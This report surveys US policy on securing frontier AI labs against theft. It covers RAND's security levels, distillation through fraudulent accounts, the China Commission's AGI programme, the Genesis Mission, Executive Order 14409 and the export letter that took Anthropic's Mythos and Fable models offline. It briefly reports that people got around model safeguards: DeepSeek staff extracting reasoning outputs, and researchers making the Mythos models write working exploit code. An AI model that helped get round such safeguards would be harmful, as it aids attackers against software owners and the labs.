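# US government and congressional positions on securing frontier AI labs

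## What has to be protected, and who in Washington is responsible?

A few private American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models and are known as frontier AI labs. US officials fear that foreign governments, especially China's, will steal what these labs have built. Since 2024 the White House, the intelligence agencies, members of Congress and a congressional advisory body have proposed ways to prevent this. They disagree about how much the government should do. Some would give the labs advice and threat intelligence and leave the rest to them. Others would impose security rules, and one would have Washington fund the development of advanced AI.

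### Weights, secrets and outputs

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring, and without paying to train it. The research organisation RAND (2024) noted that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

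Weights are also the easiest asset to guard. They are a single digital object, terabytes in size, and few people who work with a model need to read the whole file. So a lab can keep a few copies on dedicated machines, let staff use them only through software that makes copying hard, and limit how fast data leaves the system. Moving one terabyte out at one megabyte a second takes more than eleven days.

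Algorithmic secrets, a lab's unpublished training methods, are small and scattered. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some fit into a few lines or a short conversation. To show their value, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It identifies 44 ways to steal such methods. The experts consulted for the study rated those that rely on people, such as picking up a careless remark at a conference, as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits each researcher to the part of the work he or she needs. This hinders research, because researchers make progress by talking to each other.

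Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without copying weights. Anyone with an account can start doing it, and locking the server rooms doesn't prevent it because the lab sells the outputs. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, points out that every AI lab uses the technique, often on its own models, and that a ban would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Labs can look for fraudulent accounts, limit suspicious traffic, and share information with other labs and the government.

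### How well defended the labs are

RAND researchers defined five security levels for model weights in a 2024 study, each based on the type of attacker it should stop. They drew on interviews with 32 experts and a catalogue of 38 methods of attack on weights. The levels became the debate's standard measure of security.

| Level | Attacker the defences can likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
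| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for policy, because SL4 is the first level meant to withstand foreign intelligence services. The top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year. The operations that SL5 should withstand are rarer, and a dedicated team tailors each one to its victim.

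The newest published assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from about May 2026, places the frontier labs at roughly SL3, which would mean they can cope with criminals but not with a determined state. This is one commentator's judgement, not an audit. It credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, such as limits on outgoing data, but also lists recent lapses at the company. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day its limited release began. In March, Anthropic had accidentally exposed source code for its Claude Code application.

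Experts disagree on how much security would be enough. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* quotes RAND as reporting that some experts thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a top state had made a priority. The essay itself estimates that the labs are at least several years from even a minimal SL5.

In the choice between private and public control, one RAND finding favours a larger role for the state. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting algorithmic secrets at the top two levels could mean shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and labs might not manage some of this without government help. But RAND also counted several US intelligence agencies among the well-funded organisations that have suffered severe breaches, so moving a lab's work into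 a government building would not make it safe.

### What officials offer as evidence of theft

The fullest public case comes from the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), published on April 16. On its summary page the committee names four routes by which China acquires AI capability:

1. Chinese firms buy chipmaking equipment, mostly within the law. They spent $38 billion on it in 2024.
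2. They buy advanced AI chips lawfully. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case.
3. They smuggle the chips that they cannot buy.
4. They extract abilities from American models through what the committee calls industrial-scale fraud, meaning distillation through false accounts and resellers.

Only distillation involves the labs directly. The chips matter here because a stolen model or method is of little use without machines to run it. The House Select Committee on China says it uses "steal" in its report's title in a "broader strategic sense", which includes some conduct that existing law does not clearly forbid.

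The strongest evidence comes from cases that ended in a conviction or guilty plea. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a start-up in China. The committee calls it the first US conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, one defendant pleaded guilty. Workers had relabelled the chips under an invented brand and declared them as adapters. Other cases had not gone beyond charges when the committee wrote. In the largest, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

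The research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds that indictments and investigative reporting point to smuggled computing power equal to nearly 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. The group's median estimate of the true total is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and its range extends to 1.6 million.

Most of the evidence on distillation comes from the AI companies. Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek staff had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, though it did not limit the problem to China. The committee's investigators also mapped the resale market, in which one wholesaler,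 Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller operators and handles over $1 million of model usage a day.

The executive branch has since made the same accusation. On April 23, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent agency heads a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

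The official case is weaker than the headlines on the role of the Chinese state and on how much copying explains Chinese firms' progress. The agencies think Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), and CyberScoop describes a practice that political leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct. Both descriptions fall well short of a state intelligence operation. The agencies also called distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement". But Fedasiuk, writing a month earlier, credited the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and expected that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it. Query counts cannot resolve this disagreement, because they measure how much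 the firms took and not how much their models improved as a result.

None of the committee's eight findings describes a foreign state copying the weights of a frontier model. RAND knew of one or arguably two leaks of leading models by 2024, from Meta and the French company Mistral, and did not attribute either to a state. The lack of public cases is weak reassurance, because national security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

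### Who can do what

No single office is in charge of protecting the labs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission only advises Congress, so its 2024 call for a government-funded drive towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI at least as good as people across all cognitive tasks) is not binding. The House China committee can investigate and make recommendations, but other committees handle the bills.

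The NSA, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and defends military networks, works to protect AI systems through its AI Security Center. It issues guidance and warnings but cannot order a private lab to follow them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests models by agreement with their developers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to make these tests mandatory and noted that CAISI still could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead with a release if CAISI missed its deadline.

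Commerce has a much stronger tool in export controls, which cover technology as well as goods. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the department used an export-control directive in June 2026 to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

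The Pentagon influences labs through its purchases. It can write conditions into a contract, but a lab can refuse them. Anthropic turned down a demand for unrestricted military use of its model and lost the deal. The Justice Department prosecutes theft after the fact. The president can direct all these agencies, but only within the powers Congress has granted. A lasting security duty for the labs would need legislation, and members of Congress have introduced several bills.

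### A scale for the proposals

The proposals fall on a scale of four steps, from the lightest government role to the heaviest.

1. Voluntary help: agencies offer guidance, warnings or tests, and a lab is free to ignore them.
2. Classified partnership: a lab and a security agency share secret threat information, tests or facilities. The lab chooses to take part and accepts conditions such as security clearances.
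3. Binding rules: the lab stays private but must meet set requirements or face a penalty, which can include losing permission to release a model.
4. Government project: the state runs or owns the development of frontier AI.

A proposal's official label doesn't reliably show where it falls on the scale. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, treats an unpublished White House framework as licensing in practice, though it isn't called that. A more useful test is what happens to a lab that declines to take part. By that test, the House China committee asks little of the labs, because none of its recommendations would require a lab to improve its own security. They would punish Chinese firms, tighten export controls and fund a centre where AI companies and the government could voluntarily share threat information.

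The Biden administration had also started with voluntary measures. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights, with no penalty for breaking the promise. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI went further by giving orders to federal agencies, but it left the labs responsible for their own security. It gave the intelligence agencies the task of protecting American AI from foreign spies, named CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, as the labs' main contact for voluntary testing, and directed the NSA to build up classified testing of models' offensive cyber abilities.

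## Has anyone in government proposed to build or own frontier AI?

In November 2024, a month after Biden's memorandum left the labs in charge of their own security, the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a far more ambitious first recommendation, that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The details look more like a very large purchasing programme than the secret government laboratory the name suggests. Private companies would do the work with public money and get priority access to scarce supplies.

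All 12 commissioners voted for the report and counted this among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations. The idea came from Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who had been Senator Chuck Schumer's national security adviser.

### What the programme would do

The Commission asked Congress for two things. One was broad authority, with funding, for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It didn't suggest an amount for the funding. Federal agencies mostly spend money that Congress grants a year at a time, so a supplier can't count on next year's order. Under a multiyear contract, the agency commits to several years of purchases and may owe a cancellation payment if the money stops. That matters to a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will take years to pay for itself.

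The other was a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, Commerce Department rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under these rules, a government order rated DO goes ahead of a supplier's ordinary commercial orders, and one rated DX goes ahead of both. A company that normally sells the item must generally accept a rated order, and must pass the rating on to its own suppliers for the parts it needs. A single DX order for servers could therefore get priority for memory and power equipment as well. The Pentagon reserves DX ratings for a few urgent programmes. In 2007 it gave one to the mine-resistant trucks it was rushing to Iraq.

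The rating would have a large gap for AI because it binds companies in the United States, while factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. An American chip designer would have to put the government's order first, but Washington couldn't compel the Taiwanese manufacturer to do the same.

Neither measure would nationalise a lab. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. That is true, but the government owned the Manhattan Project's main plants and the bombs it produced, and the army controlled its security. The Commission's proposal includes the contracts but not government ownership or army control of security. The Commission has been willing to propose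 state ownership elsewhere, and a year later it called for a government-owned, contractor-run factory to make military drones.

On the four-step scale, the proposal matches a government project in ambition and funding, but the government would neither run nor own the labs. It would mainly compel suppliers, because an American maker of servers or transformers would have little room to refuse a rated order, whereas a lab could turn down a contract. In principle, the Pentagon could also place a rated order with a lab for services the lab already sells.

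The Commission did not specify who would control the AGI. It wrote of "acquiring" an AGI capability, and Kuiken told Axios that he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. A contract could give the government its own copy of the weights, exclusive use of them, or only an account like any other customer's. That choice would determine how much control the government had.

The ten key recommendations also include nothing on protecting a lab's weights or algorithmic secrets. The Commission did worry about technology reaching China by other routes. It asked for stronger enforcement of export controls and for limits on American investment there, and it warned that Chinese users could get advanced computing power through cloud services outside China. None of this would stop a spy inside a lab. This gap is serious in a plan to speed up AI development, because success would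 give thieves more to take. The original Manhattan Project had military security and still lost bomb designs to Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

### Was China racing to AGI?

The Commission argued that whichever country leads in key technologies, above all those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. Its findings on AI were less alarming than its recommendation. It found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, while each country had some advantages in data. China was advancing quickly and investing heavily, but with "mixed success". These findings are evidence of strong competition, but they don't show that Beijing had an AGI programme.

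Commissioner Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, went further. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters, in a story carried by the Indian news site ThePrint. He argued that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. As a modest example of how government and industry might work together, he suggested quicker permits for data centres, because a shortage of energy infrastructure was holding back the training of large models.

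The journalist Garrison Lovely challenged the claim on the day the report came out. In its 793 pages he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race for it. He also looked at China's public 2017 national plan, which set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion by his estimate. A commercial forecast already expected the Chinese market to reach $155 billion by then. Lovely thought the target showed that China wanted a large AI industry, but that it was far less ambitious than one would expect from a government planning for AGI.

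He also found that the Commission had referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. The more damaging mistake is in the recommendation itself, which defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different thresholds, and a programme that pays companies to reach AGI needs a single one to judge whether they have succeeded.

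Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. Lovely worried that a public call for a race could help start one.

The technical errors are embarrassing, but they have little bearing on what China was doing. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, and public statements may hide the truth. But Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't pursuing AGI. His main point still holds, which is that the Commission was asking for something like a wartime effort without having shown that China was racing to build AGI.

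Kuiken defended the programme in general terms in an Axios interview three months later, without addressing Lovely. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This argument for precaution can be reasonable when acting late would be very harmful, but it also means that a lack of evidence can never count against the programme. DeepSeek had just released R1, which came close to the American frontier and made his warning look more credible. However, R1 showed what a Chinese company could do and gave little evidence of the Chinese state's goals.

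When asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken agreed that there were risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice-chair, was more concerned about complacency, but he didn't expect the new administration to reject all regulation.

Later work has tended to support Lovely's reading of Chinese policy. In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, the researcher Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers were aiming to spread AI through the economy as a general-purpose technology rather than to reach AGI. *Two Loops* (2026), from the Commission's own research group, had described a similar strategy a month earlier, in which China's freely available models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots. A country following that strategy may still want to steal American models,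 which would also be useful in factories. The case for protecting the labs therefore doesn't depend on China racing to AGI, as the case for a crash programme largely does.

### What became of the call

Congress has not created the programme. In early 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, who were busy with the budget. Lawmakers do sometimes take up the Commission's ideas. Kuiken credits it with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology firms.

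The Commission itself did not renew the call in public. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 items, and an AGI programme is not among the published ones. Recommendation 8, on technology competition with China, can't be checked because it appears only in a classified annex.

Quantum computing replaced AGI as the Commission's proposed national mission. The Commission asked for a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, with significant funding, new laboratories and a software institute. It wanted American quantum computers to outperform ordinary ones in three areas: cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. That target is much clearer than the AGI definition. The Commission also acknowledged that, for the purposes of the recommendation, it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is probably hiding its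 best work. It had not acknowledged any such presumption about AGI in 2024.

The AI recommendations on the 2025 list were mostly about chips. The Commission wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in advanced chips. For chips above a certain performance level, it wanted Chinese customers to rent American computing power through the cloud instead of buying the hardware. Cloud providers would have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious use. These rules would bind chip exporters and cloud companies, but they would not make labs guard their models better.

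A change of membership does not explain the shift. The Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) no longer lists Helberg as a commissioner, but it still lists Kuiken, who had thought of the programme, and Schriver. When Kuiken and fellow commissioner Leland Miller discussed the report on a podcast, ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, the reform they pressed for was a single agency for export controls and sanctions. By November 2026, Schriver and Kuiken, the two who had publicly defended the AGI plan, were the Commission's chair and vice-chair.

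Even so, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) does not include the plan in its account of their 30 new recommendations. The AI proposals it describes are defensive. Anyone wanting to use a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed, including for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

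The chip certificate addresses the same shortage as the DX rating. In 2024 the Commission wanted the rating to move American AI orders to the front of the queue, and in 2026 it wanted the certificate to keep Chinese orders from crowding them out. The certificate costs the Treasury little and requires no AGI programme.

The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) addresses theft, most visibly in a chapter on data called "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize". The next chapter covers the AI stack, the layers of technology from chips to finished models, and its title presents the problem as China's bid to control that stack "from Wafer to Weights". None of the recommendations that Radio Free Asia describes would require or help American labs to protect their weights.

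### The Genesis Mission

President Trump revived the Manhattan Project comparison for a different effort, the Genesis Mission, which he created by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to link its national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, federal scientific data and AI models in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to run simulations, test hypotheses and direct automated experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors.

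| | Commission's proposal, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach AGI before China | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Legal status | Recommendation to Congress | Executive order in force |
| Who runs it | Left to the executive branch | Energy Department and its national laboratories |
| Role of AI companies | Main contractors | Partners supplying models, computing and expertise |
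| Money | New multiyear funding from Congress | Depends on what Congress appropriates |
| Priority for supplies | DX rating | None in the order |
| Security | Nothing in the recommendation | Classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity rules for the platform |

Genesis puts the government more directly in charge, because the Energy Department operates the platform and owns its core supercomputers. The government also takes part in training models under Genesis, though these are specialised tools for science. The department depends on the labs for general-purpose frontier models. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

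The order puts more emphasis on security than the Commission did. It requires vetting of outside users and sets cybersecurity standards for partners who work with the platform's data and models. But these duties come with access to the platform, so they protect government data and whatever a company brings to the joint work. They don't protect a lab's most valuable weights on its own servers or in a commercial cloud. Genesis therefore doesn't carry out the Commission's plan, and it does little about the theft of frontier models.

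### Public stakes in the labs

The proposal for the most state ownership came from the left. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed that the public should own half of the big AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes his bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Under the bill, certain AI companies would make a one-time transfer of 50 per cent of their equity to a government-managed fund headed by a seven-member commission. As the fund grew in value, it would make payments directly to the public.

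The government would also get votes and seats on company boards. Because it would hold half the equity, its representatives could press a lab to spend more on security or to slow a release. That would give the government more power inside the labs than anything the Commission proposed. The bill's purpose, however, was to share the wealth that AI creates, and the Congressional Research Service discusses it alongside ideas such as a universal basic income. The Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the equity transfer as unconstitutional.

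Trump was interested in a stake as well, though he spoke of a "partnership". He reportedly discussed the idea with people in the industry, but as of July 2026 the White House had released no details. Without them it is hard to say how much control he had in mind. The deals his administration had already made with other companies covered a wide range:

- In the chipmaker Intel, the Commerce Department made an equity investment of $8.9 billion.
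- Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue with the government in return for permission to export chips.
- In U.S. Steel, the government took a "golden share", a special share that can carry a veto over major company decisions, as a condition of approving the firm's sale to Nippon Steel.

The golden share would matter most for a lab's security because it could let the government block a foreign sale or a move of sensitive work abroad without buying much of the company. A share of revenue would bring in money but give officials no say over how the lab protected its models.

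David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, objected to government ownership. He had already opposed a milder form of state support in November 2025, when people in the industry were discussing federal guarantees for AI investment. He ruled out a bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. That argument works well against rescuing a company with public money, but it is weaker on security, because a foreign government needs to steal from only one developer.

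The Congressional Research Service notes that national security and international competition are often reasons for the government's deals in minerals, chips and quantum computing. Security could also have been a reason for public stakes in AI labs, but the public argument was mainly about who should profit. A much more cautious proposal, a 2025 House bill, explicitly addresses theft. It would have the NSA study what a government-run project to build frontier AI would involve.

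At the end of August 2026, the Sanders plan was still a bill, and the Congressional Research Service described Trump's idea only as reported discussions.

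## What has the executive branch offered the labs, and what has it demanded?

The executive branch has influenced the labs without a stake in them or a new law. Until the spring of 2026 it mostly gave advice and made plans. Then, within one month, President Trump offered the labs voluntary testing and help with security, and the Commerce Department imposed a rule that led Anthropic to take its newest models offline.

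### The NSA's advice on guarding weights

The government's advice on storing weights is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA's AI Security Center wrote with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is meant for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, not for the frontier labs. In its press release, the NSA (2024) named defence contractors and the owners of national security systems as intended readers. The agencies refer developers to separate guidelines.

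Even so, the advice on weights is specific:

- Let only a few privileged users reach the weights, and require two people to act together.
- Encrypt the stored weights, and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys apart from the data they unlock.
- Put the weights in an isolated vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network.
- Switch off hardware connections the machine doesn't need, and shield it against side channels (clues such as electromagnetic emissions that leak what a computer is doing).
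- Make the model's interfaces return as little data as a task requires, and watch for users who collect its answers in bulk.

A frontier lab could use nearly all of this, because it runs the models it trains and a vault protects a model the same way whoever trained it. The last item is also an early defence against distillation. The advice is poorly suited to training, because the weights change constantly across thousands of chips and researchers need to examine and alter them. It also offers little protection for algorithmic secrets. The agencies recommend access controls on source code and security training for staff, but they don't discuss vetting employees or compartmentalising research.

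None of this guidance binds a private lab. The agencies call the measures best practices and expect readers to adapt them to their own risks. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the same five countries published newer guidance in May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. That guidance deals with agents in critical infrastructure and defence, which is a different problem from protecting a lab's weights.

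### From the Action Plan to partnerships

The White House addressed the labs' own security in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A short passage on protecting AI innovations calls for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with leading American developers and help them defend themselves against hackers, insiders and other threats. The passage sets no budget or deadline and does not require labs to take part.

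The plan is more concrete about the government's own computers. Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2025) describes its call for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. These should withstand attacks by the most capable states, which is roughly what RAND means by SL5. The plan also calls for new technical standards for building them and for agencies to make more use of classified computing. These measures would protect models that the government runs. A lab would benefit if it built its own data centres to the same standards, but the plan doesn't require that.

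The plan also called for a centre for sharing information about threats. Converge Digest's *America's AI Action Plan Prioritizes Infrastructure and Semiconductor Revitalization* lists it as a job for Homeland Security, with critical infrastructure as the main audience. There has been little visible progress on the centre. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) asked how the White House was coordinating the plan and what might hinder it. Three months later the House China committee was still recommending money for a threat-sharing centre.

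The most substantial follow-up was a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026. It directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The NSA's AI Security Center got the job of forming partnerships with willing companies. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, lists what these could involve:

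- joint exercises in which experts attack a lab's defences to find the weak points;
- help with vetting staff;
- stronger security at data centres;
- security research that companies couldn't do alone;
- protection against distillation.

Help with vetting could be the most valuable of these. RAND's researchers had found that labs might need the government's help to protect algorithmic secrets at the highest levels, and companies cannot see the files that intelligence agencies use for background checks. Under the partnerships, the NSA would go from publishing advice to working inside labs that invite it in. That is close to the classified partnership on the four-step scale. But Horizon's list, which dates from June 2026, describes possibilities and is not evidence that any lab has received this help.

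The memorandum also continued the plan for secure computing. According to Horizon, the Energy Department is to commission new high-security facilities and an AI "test range" for national security work, and the NSA is to help write baseline security practices for the defence and intelligence agencies.

Another provision requires agency heads to end agreements with firms that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). If officials applied that to security partnerships as well as to purchases, a lab that quarrelled with the White House could lose its protection along with its contracts, even though foreign spies would have no less reason to attack it.

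### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is mainly about what AI models could do to other people's computers. Its opening policy statement includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section assigns an agency to help a lab guard its weights. The closest provision is an instruction to the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

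For the labs, the important part is section 3, which sets up a process for new models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of a model's advanced cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
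3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order defines a covered frontier model only by this procedure. There is no published test score and no computing-power threshold, so a lab can't tell from the text whether its next model will qualify. Since the tests measure only cyber abilities, a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the process.

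The order also leaves open what "access" means. It could mean a copy of the weights or just an account on the lab's servers, and a copy would give thieves a second place to steal the weights from. The order makes access subject to cybersecurity, confidentiality and insider-risk requirements, which would reduce that danger if officials enforced them well.

The drafting went fairly well for industry. A May version allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Horizon says David Sacks reportedly stepped in to delay an earlier version, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach.

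The choice of the NSA to judge the models was more contentious. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency would make the designation instead of a civilian body. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluation and asked for a bigger role for CAISI. The order lists CAISI's parent agency as one to consult but doesn't mention CAISI itself. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers and can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of real attacks. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for the abilities it would be judging.

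Section 3(c), which is supposed to reassure the labs, states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This limits only section 3, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Agencies could therefore still use another statute as a basis for licensing, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

Officials completed the testing framework in August but kept it secret. The companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished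 in mid-October.

Conner calls the framework licensing, which is a stronger claim than the public evidence supports, because nobody outside the arrangement can check what happens to a lab that refuses. There are signs of pressure, though. In June the White House openly urged Meta to submit its models for review as other companies had done, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). Later that month another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called the restriction a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

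At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. They promised independent audits, internal controls and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The controls Duball describes are meant to stop models from misbehaving, for example by hacking into systems. The companies' 2023 promise to the Biden White House was more specific about theft, since it mentioned unreleased weights.

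### The export letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its newly released Mythos and Fable models. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, known as a deemed export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest legal account.

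Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that Friday, although the letter did not forbid Americans to use them. The company said it had no technically feasible way to block only foreigners at such short notice (Kahn 2026, Fortune).

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters, which had obtained the letter (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026). Public reporting suggests the more immediate trigger was an American company telling senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone who used it could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to attack them. On this account, officials were worried that foreign spies would use the models through ordinary access, not that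 they would steal the weights. The licence requirement contained no measures for storing weights more safely.

Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

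The administration retreated in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also recorded that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". The administration had cut off Anthropic's newest products ten days after signing an order that made such cooperation voluntary, and it had Anthropic's commitment two weeks later. Anthropic might have agreed anyway, but those products were offline while it negotiated.

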